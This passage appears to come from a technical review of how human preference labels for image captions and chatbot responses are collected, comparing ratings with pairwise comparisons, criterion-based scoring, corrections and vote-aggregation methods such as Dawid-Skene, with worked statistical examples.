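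These scales can differ a lot, even among experts. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 paintings in both formats. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. The scores varied this much even though all the experts had studied reference paintings for each score and could look at them again while rating. Some of the variation may reflect the paintings, since each group of five experts judged a different category.

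Comparisons avoid the problem of some annotators rating more strictly than others, because an annotator who is strict with both captions still prefers the same one. Converting each person's ratings into choices gives much of the same benefit. If one annotator rates captions A and B 5 and 4, and a stricter one rates them 3 and 2, both prefer A. The conversion misses only preferences too slight to change the ratings. Differences in strictness therefore do the most harm when a dataset mixes scores from different people.

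Comparisons also have drawbacks. Annotators have to weigh the shoppers against the skylight and make a single choice. Two annotators who would agree perfectly on ratings, both giving each caption a 4, might still choose different captions. A comparison also doesn't record whether the winner is good. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual chatbot responses, people still picked a winner 53% of the time when they had found hallucinations in both responses.

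### Ties and strength of preference

In some datasets, annotators can call a tie. Each annotator must then decide for themselves how small a difference is too small to matter. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, individual experts called ties in anywhere from 0% to 25.7% of comparisons.

Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which Zhao and colleagues use, adds a parameter ν for how readily people declare ties:

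P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + ν exp((r(A) + r(B))/2)]

The probability of a tie has the same denominator, with the ν term as the numerator. With the earlier scores of 1.4 and 1.0 and ν at 0.5, annotators choose A 48% of the time, choose B 32% of the time and call a tie 20% of the time. Two annotators give the same answer 37% of the time, compared with 52% when ν is 0 and there are no ties. Agreement figures from datasets with and without ties are therefore hard to compare.

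In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two chatbot responses from 1 to 5, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both as invalid, but the study left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers. Agreement on the raw answers was 0.489, measured by a weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily.

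The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs on which even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. Kappa rose mostly because these steps removed disagreement. For example, if four annotators answer -3, 2, 2 and 3, the procedure discards the -3, which indicates a strong preference for the first response.

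When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons detect finer differences. They may be right, but the same procedure can also make forced guesses look consistent. If annotators picked one of the two "slightly better" answers at random, three annotators would produce an overall preference on 25% of pairs. Five would produce one on every pair, because at least three of their answers would always match.

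Asking for strength also brings back a private scale, since annotators can differ on what "much better" means.

### Order effects

Annotators may favor a caption because of where it appears. Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. The helpfulness ratings also tended to favor the second response, so the second responses may have been better. However, annotators gave those ratings in the same task, so the order could have influenced the ratings too.

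*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had a cleaner check for order effects because its annotators rated responses separately as well as comparing them. In comparisons, they chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. The first responses also received more top ratings when shown alone (23% against 16%), which suggests a difference in quality. *PARIKSHA* tested order effects directly by repeating 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and people gave consistent answers over 90% of the time on average.

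Putting the captions in random order prevents a habit of choosing one side from favoring either caption. Suppose 10% of votes go to whichever caption is on the right. If A is always on the left, its choice probability in the market example falls from 0.60 to 0.54. With random sides, the habit adds only a little noise, and the probability falls to 0.59.

### CapArena's switch from scores to comparisons

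To rank 14 vision-language models and human writers on detailed captions, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, first asked annotators to score each caption from 1 to 5, following Hodosh and colleagues. Most captions covered the main content of the image, so annotators struggled to choose a precise score. Their consistency was low, though the paper gives no figure for it.

Hodosh and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha of 0.81 on a similar scale. The captions they rated ranged from perfect to unrelated to the image, while the CapArena captions were mostly adequate. CapArena's narrower range of quality probably explains much of the difference.

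Cheng and colleagues then switched to comparisons. The annotators were graduate students in natural language processing, including the paper's first four authors. They labeled 100 captions as a trial and refined the guidelines together in workshops. The guidelines were to look for precise and informative captions, penalize hallucinations heavily and not reward length for its own sake. Annotators could call a tie.

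Between October 2024 and February 2025, the annotators made 6,522 comparisons at an average of 142 seconds each, or about 257 hours of work in total. Experts checked labels along the way, and the platform alerted them when an annotator was consistently faster than average. The researchers ignored any answer submitted in under five seconds.

When different annotators repeated 400 of the comparisons, agreement was 0.782. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to different views about which parts of an image to emphasize, rather than to mistakes. In one of their examples, two captions describe a mural. The first mentions a serene figure, possibly a deity, with a halo-like glow, and the second mentions a woman with long dark hair and a blue robe. The first was judged more informative, but a reader who wanted to picture the mural might have preferred the second.

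The explanation is plausible, especially since the guidelines told annotators to judge for themselves which details were important. But the paper reports no test of it, such as asking people who disagreed to look again. Long captions contain many small claims, so annotators could easily have missed some errors.

Agreement was 0.683 when ties counted as an answer. It fell from 0.810 for the pairs of models furthest apart in the final ranking to 0.620 for the closest pairs. The platform showed closely matched models more often because those comparisons were the most useful for determining the ranking. A random sample of pairs would probably have produced higher agreement.

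Since the ratings have no published agreement figure, CapArena can't show how much comparisons helped.

### Audio captions

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report figures for both formats in *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* They collected judgments on descriptions of sounds from the Clotho and AudioCaps datasets. Four annotators first rated each of 100 captions from 1 to 4 for relevance and fluency. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.18 for Clotho and 0.23 for AudioCaps, and the annotators said the task was difficult.

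When annotators compared captions, kappa rose to 0.48 for Clotho and 0.33 for AudioCaps. Four annotators judged each of 3,421 pairs and could answer "I'm not sure".

However, the material had changed along with the format. For each of 250 clips per dataset, one pair included a caption from a different, randomly chosen clip. These pairs made up about 15% of the total and should have been easy to judge. The researchers also filtered out most pairs of very similar captions, which would have been hard to tell apart.

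If annotators always agreed on pairs containing a wrong caption, and the two answers were equally common in the remaining pairs, a rough estimate of kappa for those remaining pairs would be about 0.39 for Clotho and 0.21 for AudioCaps. Under these assumptions, the improvement for AudioCaps disappears, but much of the improvement for Clotho remains.

Fleiss' kappa also treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 4. This makes the ratings look less consistent than they would under a measure that accounts for the distance between them.

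### The same items in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev used the same items and annotators for both methods. They recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course and trained them for an hour. The items were 720 chatbot dialogues, each with two possible responses. Annotators rated the responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared them. Two people judged each item. The researchers asked them to judge "quality" but left the term undefined to allow for personal interpretations.

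After the researchers converted each person's ratings into choices, kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons. Other measures of agreement depend on how ties are counted. Annotators gave exactly the same answer more often with comparisons (59%) than with ratings (54%), but if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, agreement was higher with ratings (86%) than with comparisons (81%).

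Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the formats produced disagreement on different items. The amount of disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount in the other. They conclude that difficulty depends more on task design than on the item.

That conclusion may be too strong. Their measure for ratings was the difference between two people's scores, which includes differences in strictness that disappear in a comparison. Two judgments per item also give a noisy estimate of how divisive the item is. Suppose that, in both formats, two annotators always agree on the same half of the items and have an independent 50% chance of disagreeing on each of the rest. Disagreement in one format would correlate with disagreement in the other at only 0.33, even though the same items are divisive in both.

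Annotators made the same choice in both formats 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50, which is higher than the kappa between different people using the same format. Some people may have changed their answer because the format changed, but others might have changed theirs even if the format had stayed the same, as some participants did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

The apparent conflict between ratings and comparisons is larger in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), but most of it involves ties. Human ratings and comparisons of the same 500 pairs of chatbot responses matched on 40.6% of pairs and gave opposite winners on 14.2%. On the remaining 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Ties were more common with ratings (40.8%) than with comparisons (30.9%).

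The mismatch between the two formats is also no larger than ordinary disagreement between annotators. When Bansal and colleagues measure agreement on comparisons, they give half credit if only one of two labels is a tie. By this rule, agreement between a fourth annotator and the majority of three others was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the two formats gives about 63% agreement (40.6% plus half of 45%).

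Some annotators' explanations suggest that they valued different things when rating responses than when comparing them. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while annotators who rated that response on its own marked it down for being dense. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, so these examples don't establish a general rule.

### Experts judging images in both formats

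The study of Chinese paintings is the best evidence for comparing items rather than rating them one at a time. Zhao and colleagues had five experts judge each category of painting on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. The experts rated every painting, rested two days, then compared about half of the possible pairs in their category.

The experts' rankings were more similar when they compared paintings than when they rated them one at a time. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges rank the items identically and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. However, each expert's ranking was based on about 24 judgments per painting for comparisons and only one for ratings. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, and the ratings about 7, so part of the advantage may come from the extra work.

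A fairer test converts each expert's ratings into choices on the same pairs. Comparisons then had a modest but fairly consistent advantage, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 against 0.306 for ratings and higher agreement in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect. However, the experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them.

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which studied how well generated images matched their prompts, concludes that side-by-side comparisons seem less reliable than ratings for the same number of annotators. On two sets of prompts, the average alpha was about 0.64 and 0.58 for ratings, but only 0.45 and 0.49 for comparisons. Asking about individual words or details was generally more reliable than asking for an overall rating.

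These figures also don't test the format directly. A model may draw some prompts well and others badly, which raises alpha for ratings, but the two images in a side-by-side comparison share a prompt and may be equally good or bad.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Material | Ratings | Comparisons | Other differences between the formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Audio captions | κ = 0.18 and 0.23 | κ = 0.48 and 0.33 | Comparisons included wrong captions |
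| Minni and colleagues | Image captions | κ = 0.69 | κ = 0.78 | Different items, tied ratings left out |
| Zhao and colleagues | Paintings | κ = 0.31 | κ = 0.37 | Ratings always came first |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot responses | κ = 0.38 | κ = 0.40 | Same items and annotators |
| Wiles and colleagues | Generated images | α = 0.64 and 0.58 | α = 0.45 and 0.49 | Ratings not converted into choices |

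Minni and colleagues' figure for comparisons covers pairs of captions for the same image. The rows use different statistics, so only differences within a row are meaningful, and even these can be misleading if the items changed.

Only two studies had the same annotators rate and compare the same items and converted the ratings into choices. Comparisons raised kappa by 0.07 among specialists who had detailed criteria for each aspect of a painting, and by 0.02 among students who had to decide for themselves what quality meant. Expertise and clear criteria may make comparisons more useful, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

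The difficulty of the choice probably matters more than the format. Ratings work well when captions range from accurate to plainly wrong. When all the captions are adequate, as in CapArena, annotators using a five-point scale give many of them the same score. A comparison can reveal a small difference that most annotators care about. If each caption has its own strengths, as in the market example, the comparison will instead show that annotators want different things.

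### A fair test on captions

A fair test of the two formats would use the same captions, annotators, criteria and training for both. Half the annotators would start with ratings and half with comparisons, so that familiarity with the images would not favor either format. The researchers would convert each person's ratings into choices on the same pairs, and allow ties in both formats or neither. They would report results for pairs with a wrong caption separately from those for pairs with two correct captions.

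Annotators would also need to repeat some items in the same format, to separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency.

The test should also give both formats the same annotator time. In Minni and colleagues' small study, rating a caption took 10.2 seconds on average, and comparing two captions for the same image took 9.5. At those speeds, rating five captions of one image would take 51 seconds, while comparing all ten possible pairs would take 95. Developers could use the time saved by rating to collect ratings from more people. The times could be very different for captions as long as CapArena's.

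Training a model on each set of labels would show which format is more useful. Minni and colleagues found that a model trained on comparisons ranked captions almost as well as one trained on the same number of ratings. But they generated the comparisons from average ratings, so a test of the two formats would still need comparisons made by people.

The format of the final evaluation can also favor ratings or comparisons. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to select chatbot responses and measured how much the selection improved the win rate over the original model. When people judged the results by comparison, the gain was 11.2 points with a reward model trained on comparisons and 5.3 with one trained on ratings. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0, respectively. A test on captions could avoid this bias by measuring something other than ratings or comparisons, such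 as whether blind readers can answer their own questions about an image from its caption.

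## Instructions, separate criteria and corrections

An annotator picking the "better" caption must first decide what "better" means. Developers can narrow the question by telling annotators what to ignore or by asking about one quality at a time. They can also have annotators correct mistakes instead of choosing a winner. These methods tend to raise agreement, but partly because the labels leave out some differences between captions.

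### Judging only major errors

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) introduces a test set for reward models that includes 791 pairs of long captions. Three experts, paid $250 an hour, judged each item. They first said whether each response was correct, then which was better, with ties allowed.

In pilot rounds, some annotators flagged points that couldn't be determined from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The new instructions limited annotators to major errors and omissions. Errors had to be objectively wrong, and omissions had to be serious, such as answering a request for a long caption with "this is a photo of a person".

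Unanimous verdicts on correctness then rose from 61% to 75%. If three people answer yes or no and don't all agree, one of the three pairs still agrees, so these figures correspond to pairwise agreement of 74% and 83%. For comparisons, the rate of "non-disagreement", which the paper does not define, rose from 63% to 75%.

Some of the gain in agreement may be due to chance. Annotators who overlook small faults call more responses correct, and annotators agree by chance more often when one label is more common. If the share of "correct" verdicts rose from 70% to 85%, three people choosing labels at random in those proportions would be unanimous 62% of the time instead of 37%. Counting omissions has the opposite effect, so we can't tell from the raw agreement rates how much annotators' judgment improved.

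The instructions also changed what counts as a correct caption. "Oil has spilled on the garage floor" makes a claim that the image does not support, so "there is a dark liquid on the garage floor" is safer for a blind reader, who can't check. But annotators who follow the instructions would ignore the difference, because nothing in the image proves that the liquid isn't oil.

The instructions defined "better" less clearly. The final guidelines still listed helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, among other things, but did not rank them. In one pair, both captions describe a bunch of carrots in several colors and received the same verdict on correctness. The preferred caption is about one and a half times as long as the other and mentions the fine rootlets and the soft focus. Another annotator could reasonably prefer the shorter one.

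*MONET* (2026), a dataset of captioned images, defines the winner more narrowly. Its annotators compared captions on 5,000 images and were supposed to choose one only if it was clearly more accurate. Otherwise they could answer that both captions were good or that neither was. Both market captions are good by this standard, so annotators who disagree about the shoppers and the skylight could give the same label, although they would still prefer different captions.

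### What disappears with contested pairs

Yasunaga and colleagues dropped a comparison if the three annotators gave three different answers or if most of them called it a tie. The rule is reasonable because a test set needs winners that its developers can defend, but it makes the task look less ambiguous than it is.

The previous section's example with ties shows the effect. Annotators choose caption A 48% of the time, B 32% and a tie 20%. With three votes per case, A gets a majority in 47% of cases and B in 24%, and the rule drops the other 29%. Dropping those cases raises the agreement rate between two annotators from 37% to 47%, although the votes themselves are unchanged. B is the winner in about a third of the remaining labels, even though more people prefer A.

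### One criterion at a time

Developers can keep more information by asking several narrow questions about the same caption. Common criteria are accuracy, coverage (how much of the important content the caption mentions) and fluency.

An early study of this approach used written answers to factual questions instead of captions. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark irrelevant or repetitive phrases, unsupported facts and missing information. Two annotators agreed on 83% of phrases for relevance, 92% of sentences for facts and 85% of answers for completeness. The researchers report lower agreement when annotators compared whole answers, but give no figure.

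Some of this agreement is due to chance. Annotators found 75% of the answers incomplete, so two annotators labeling at random in that proportion would agree about 63% of the time. After correcting for chance, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.6.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of feedback. The completeness model was correct on 70.9% of pairs, and the overall preference model on 57.2%. They take this to suggest that overall comparisons are more ambiguous. However, the completeness labels came from a formula that compared each answer with a corrected version, whereas people chose the overall winners directly. A formula always gives the same result for the same pair, so its labels might be easier to predict even if people found both questions equally hard.

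The study also trained one policy on the clearer labels from the separate criteria and another on overall preferences. Annotators found fewer factual errors in the first policy's answers. When they judged overall quality, they preferred the first policy's answers on 61 of 200 questions and the second's on 49, and called the other 90 ties. The gap between 61 and 49 could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that people liked the more accurate answers better.

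### Stating the criterion for each pair

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has a test set in which each item contains a prompt, two responses, a written criterion and a label for which response is better by that criterion. For the market alley, A would be better by the criterion "says more about what people are doing", and B by "says more about the light". Annotators could agree unanimously on both labels, which together would record the trade-off that a single vote hides. The image-to-text pairs in the test set have an average of 2.8 criteria each.

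Three doctoral students who co-authored the paper wrote the criteria and labeled the responses. They removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they could not reach a consensus. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 but doesn't state whether the calculation includes the removed samples. If it covers only the remaining 62%, it is a poor measure of how often people would agree on a new pair.

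Annotators still disagreed on some samples that had a stated criterion. If both percentages refer to the original samples, they failed to agree on 15 of every 77 samples with an acceptable criterion, or about 19%. Some criteria depend heavily on the annotator's judgment, such as whether the first stanza of a poem "vividly" describes two cats in a photograph.

Jin and colleagues argue that explicit criteria make annotator diversity less important because they leave less room for personal interpretation. This is plausible for the labels but not for the choice of criteria, since three computer science students may never think of the question that a blind shopper would ask first.

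A judge may also fail to apply the criterion. Jin and colleagues asked language models for a preference without any criterion, then checked their accuracy once the criterion was stated. When the correct answer conflicted with the model's original preference, accuracy was about 26% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 19% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and some of the drop may come from misread images, because a model that misread an image would probably be wrong both times, which would put the pair in the conflicting group. People can have a similar problem, for example if an annotator who dislikes clumsy writing gives a clumsy caption a lower score for accuracy.

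Writing the preference down can still help in practice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models for text, found that language models labeled pairs better when they had a description of the preference. It also warns that some preferences remain ill-defined or are not universal, even with a structured procedure.

### Who sets the weights

Training a policy usually requires a single reward, so developers have to recombine the criterion scores. In the earlier model of a vote, these scores measure the differences between the captions (d) but not how much each difference matters to a person (w), so even perfectly reliable scores can't determine which weights are right. A modest rise in the weight on appearance made B the favorite instead of A in that model.

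Wu and colleagues chose the weights themselves: 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. They looked for a combination that let all three rewards rise during training, which doesn't measure what readers want. When they lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the answers became 46% longer on average. They see changing the weights as a way to adapt a model to different users, but the developers' choice of weights also strongly affects what everyone else reads.

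Current methods for training caption models raise the same question. For Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, a vision-language model scores each caption from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, and three fixed weights combine the scores. Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, have a model write a list of criteria for each image and give each one a weight. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the caption meets:

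reward = Σ wₖbₖ / Σ wₖ

Here bₖ is 1 if the caption meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives "mentions the shoppers" a weight of 2 and "mentions the skylight" a weight of 1. Caption A then scores 0.67 and B scores 0.33. Swapping the weights reverses the result. The model bases its criteria on the image, some reference captions and a sample of the policy's own captions, so readers don't directly influence them. *RubiCap* (2026), which also uses criteria written for each image, lets users steer them through the prompt. A developer who knows what the captions are for could say so there.

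A single criterion can also contain implicit weights. The mathematical analysis in *VCap* treats all facts about an image as interchangeable, so mentioning a floor tile improves coverage as much as mentioning the shoppers. The resulting reward agreed with human preferences on 61.1% of the pairs tested, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Poor weights, scoring errors or disagreement among the annotators could each explain some of the mismatch.

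Developers could estimate the weights instead of choosing them. They would keep the separate scores, ask the intended readers to pick the better caption overall in some of the pairs, and find the weights that best predict those choices. If blind and sighted readers needed different weights, the developers could train for each group without collecting the scores again.

### Correcting captions instead of ranking them

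For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had annotators rewrite the parts of a response that were wrong. They start from the difference between a preferred response and a rejected one, Y, which they divide into three parts:

Y = Yₚ + Yₛ + Yₙ

Yₚ is the behavior that people prefer, such as accuracy. Yₛ is shallow bias: features, such as certain words, that are common in winning responses but played no part in the judgment. Yₙ is linguistic variance, the different ways of saying the same thing. A vote between two separately written captions mixes all three. If an annotator changes only "three lamps" to "two lamps" in a caption, the preference between the two versions is almost entirely about the number of lamps.

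The researchers collected corrected responses to 1,400 prompts. The original responses came from Muffin, the vision-language model they wanted to improve. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Each original response and its corrected version form a preference pair for DPO. Ordinary DPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, so a few corrected tokens can have little influence. RLHF-V gives them extra weight:

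log π(y|x) = (1/N) × [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ × Σ log p(corrected tokens)]

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and dividing by N prevents longer responses from getting higher scores. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. In a response with 60 unchanged tokens and 5 corrected ones, the corrected tokens then have 29% of the total weight, compared with 8% if all tokens count equally.

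The table shows the percentage of responses in which people found hallucinations. MHumanEval has 146 items, 96 of which come from MMHal-Bench, so the two columns are not independent.

| Model | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin before this training | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| Muffin trained only on VQAv2 | 65.1 | 58.3 |
| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 54.2 |
| RLHF-V (corrections with extra weight) | 55.5 | 52.1 |
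| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6 | 65.6 |

VQAv2 is a dataset of questions about images with short human answers. Training on it alone produced half of the improvement on MHumanEval, so the corrections account for only part of it. They had a larger effect on invented or misidentified objects. The share of responses with an object error was 33.6% for Muffin, 34.3% after VQAv2 training and 21.9% for RLHF-V. The drop from Muffin to RLHF-V is the 34.8% relative reduction that the paper's abstract reports. The benefit of the extra weight is less certain, since 57.5% and 55.5% differ by only three responses.

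### Are corrections more efficient than comparisons?

LLaVA-RLHF, the model that Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons, hallucinated more than RLHF-V. On a separate test of common objects in long descriptions, 38.1% of its responses contained hallucinations, compared with 12.2% for RLHF-V. The two projects started from different base models, so these results can't show which kind of feedback works better.

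Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled test by training Muffin on 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons, all of which concerned hallucination. Training on 200 corrected responses reduced hallucination about as much as training on the 2,200 comparisons did.

This is good evidence that corrections are efficient, but the factor of ten is probably too high. Annotators corrected Muffin's own responses, so the corrections dealt with its own mistakes, while the comparisons dealt with another model's. A correction also contains more information than a vote and probably takes longer. At 2.65 segments per response, 200 corrected responses contain about 530 separate corrections. A fairer test would collect both kinds of feedback on the same responses and give annotators the same total time for each.

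### What corrections leave out

The market captions contain no errors for annotators to correct, so they produce no preference pair. Yu and colleagues describe a corrected response as "factually optimal", but a caption can be free of errors without mentioning the shoppers. Correcting a sentence about the skylight cannot show whether the sentence should have been about the shoppers instead.

Corrections may also teach a model to say less, because the easiest way to fix a sentence about an object that isn't there is to delete it. On a benchmark scored by GPT-4, the model's score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 after training, although its score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1. The researchers consider its overall helpfulness comparable to the base model's. The drop in detailed description is small and may have other causes, but counting hallucinations would not reveal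 this kind of loss.

In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues trained their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V, a stronger model. Its responses then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share with hallucinations on MHumanEval rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. Readers might disagree about whether much more detail is worth a few more errors. Corrections identify the errors but do not show how much extra detail would make up for one.

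Corrections don't rank two accurate captions, which can be an advantage when developers don't know who will read them. A forced choice trains the policy toward the tastes of whoever happened to vote, while corrections leave it freer to write either caption.

### Reliability gained and validity lost

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give an example of researchers pursuing agreement too hard. A UCLA project used detailed rules to sort television programs by how violent they were. The rules produced high agreement, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

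One example doesn't show that detailed rules usually have this effect. Kraus and Kroll argue more broadly that how detailed the rules should be depends on the question. If annotators are counting something visible, disagreement means someone has made a mistake. But when a question requires them to draw on their own experience and beliefs, they can reasonably differ, and rigid rules can stop them from using what they know.

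Judging captions involves both kinds of question. Strict instructions or corrections remove a good deal of error about the number of lamps and lose little of value. Telling annotators to consider only accuracy would produce agreement about the shoppers and the skylight by removing the choice. Naming a reader, such as the blind visitor in the earlier example, also narrows the question but leaves annotators free to consider everything that would matter to that reader.

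Higher agreement alone doesn't show that new instructions have improved the labels, since reliable labels can still be invalid. Developers can check by asking a small group of intended readers to judge some of the same pairs without the narrow instructions.

They can also separate the two questions by having one group of annotators correct the factual errors in both captions and another compare the corrected versions for a specified reader, with ties allowed. This would cost more than collecting a single vote, and the second group would probably still disagree about some pairs. But fewer of those disagreements would come from errors that one annotator noticed and another missed.

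## Combining votes and estimating annotator reliability

Annotators will disagree on some pairs even with good instructions, so developers with several votes per pair must decide how to use them. Most keep only the majority's choice. Others give more weight to annotators who seem reliable, or drop pairs on which annotators disagree. These methods remove mistakes, but they can also remove preferences that only a minority holds.

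### Majority voting

Suppose 65% of the pool prefers caption A. A single vote names A 65% of the time. The majority of three votes does so 72% of the time:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72

With five votes, the figure is 76%. Going from one vote to three triples the cost of a label and raises the figure by 7 percentage points, and two more votes add about 5.

Majority labels also make preferences look stronger than they are. If A wins 65% of single votes, a reward model trained on those votes learns a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.62. With majorities of three, A wins 72% of the time and the gap grows to 0.94. With majorities of five, it is 1.18. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022), a theoretical study, predicts that in general, models trained on majority labels become less calibrated as the number of votes behind each label rises, so their probabilities drift further from how often people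 choose each answer. Training on every vote separately avoids this.

### More votes or more pairs

A budget of 15,000 votes can cover 15,000 pairs once or 5,000 pairs three times. If p is 0.65 for every pair, the first option produces about 9,750 labels that match the pool's favorite and 5,250 that don't. The second option, with each label decided by majority vote, produces about 3,590 that match and 1,410 that don't. The second set is cleaner, but it covers a third as many pairs, so the reward model is trained on fewer kinds of scenes and mistakes.

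Taking the majority also discards information. At p = 0.65, a majority label carries about 70% of the Fisher information in the three votes it combines, so 5,000 majority labels carry as much information as about 10,500 single votes.

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared labeling 12,000 examples once with labeling 4,000 examples three times on four language tasks. Labeling more examples once gave better results on every task and with every model. The average score was 81.5 against 80.4 for detecting offensive language, and 58.7 against 56.9 for judging how two sentences relate.

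As a compromise, they also labeled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and used the other 2,000 labels on the 1,000 examples with the highest loss. This raised the two averages only slightly, to 81.6 and 59.1. The method might work less well for captions, because a high loss can come from a mistake or from a minority vote on a pair like the market captions. If p is 0.60, two more votes would overrule that minority vote only 36% of the time, since both would have to go to the favorite.

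The quality of extra pairs also matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an initial dataset hardly improved its reward models, while adding curated pairs improved them steadily.

Developers need several votes per pair to measure how divided people are. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used sentence pairs with 100 labels each and trained models on random subsets of those labels. About 10 labels per item gave most of the improvement in predicting what share of people chose each answer. Ranking items by how much people disagreed took 20 to 50. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the study doesn't show whether ten labels on one item are more useful than one label on each of ten items. The task had three possible answers, and a choice between two captions may need fewer votes.

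Public preference datasets have far fewer votes per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists averages of 4 for MultiPref, 3.5 for HelpSteer2 and 7.56 for a set of summaries.

Test sets benefit more clearly from repeated votes. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models, based on five datasets with several labels per item. For each dataset, at least one metric gave a reliable comparison with 1,000 labels or fewer in total, but this almost always took more than 10 labels per item. Metrics that use the full distribution of answers gained the most from extra labels.

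A developer with 15,000 votes might therefore use 3,000 for a test set of 250 pairs with 12 votes each, and the rest for 12,000 training pairs with one vote each. But the training pairs would then have no second vote to check an annotator against.

### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates the correct labels and the annotators' error rates together. For caption pairs, a simple version works as follows:

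1. Guess each pair's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator by how often they match the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to annotators with high scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. To see what the reweighting does, suppose that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds in favor of A are

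(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4

The probability that A is correct is therefore 0.8, although most of the votes went to B.

The full model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer when a particular answer is correct. If the labels record which side the annotator chose, the matrix can capture a habit of picking the caption on the right.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods in a simulation with 12 annotators, two of whom were usually wrong. With five votes per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94.4% of the correct labels, compared with 87.3% for majority voting. When mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Every item in the simulation had a correct label, so the results show how well the method finds mistakes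 but not how it handles differences in taste.

The original model also has no term for difficulty, so an annotator who happens to get many close pairs will look less reliable. An extension called GLAD adds one. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, it sets the probability of a correct label to

1/(1 + exp(-αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1.

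All these estimates need enough votes. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which presents a related method for ranking AI systems, warns that reliability estimates can be unstable when labels are sparse. It also notes that majority voting often gives a similar ranking when most annotators agree.

### Reliability scores in preference training

RE-PO, the method by Cao and colleagues, can work with one vote per pair because it checks each vote against the policy's own prediction. Let η be the annotator's reliability, and let q be the probability that the policy currently gives to the annotator's choice being the better caption. The probability that the label is correct is

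w = qη / (qη + (1 - q)(1 - η))

If an annotator has a reliability of 0.9 and the policy gives their choice a probability of 0.2, then w is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. With a reliability of 0.7, w is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37.

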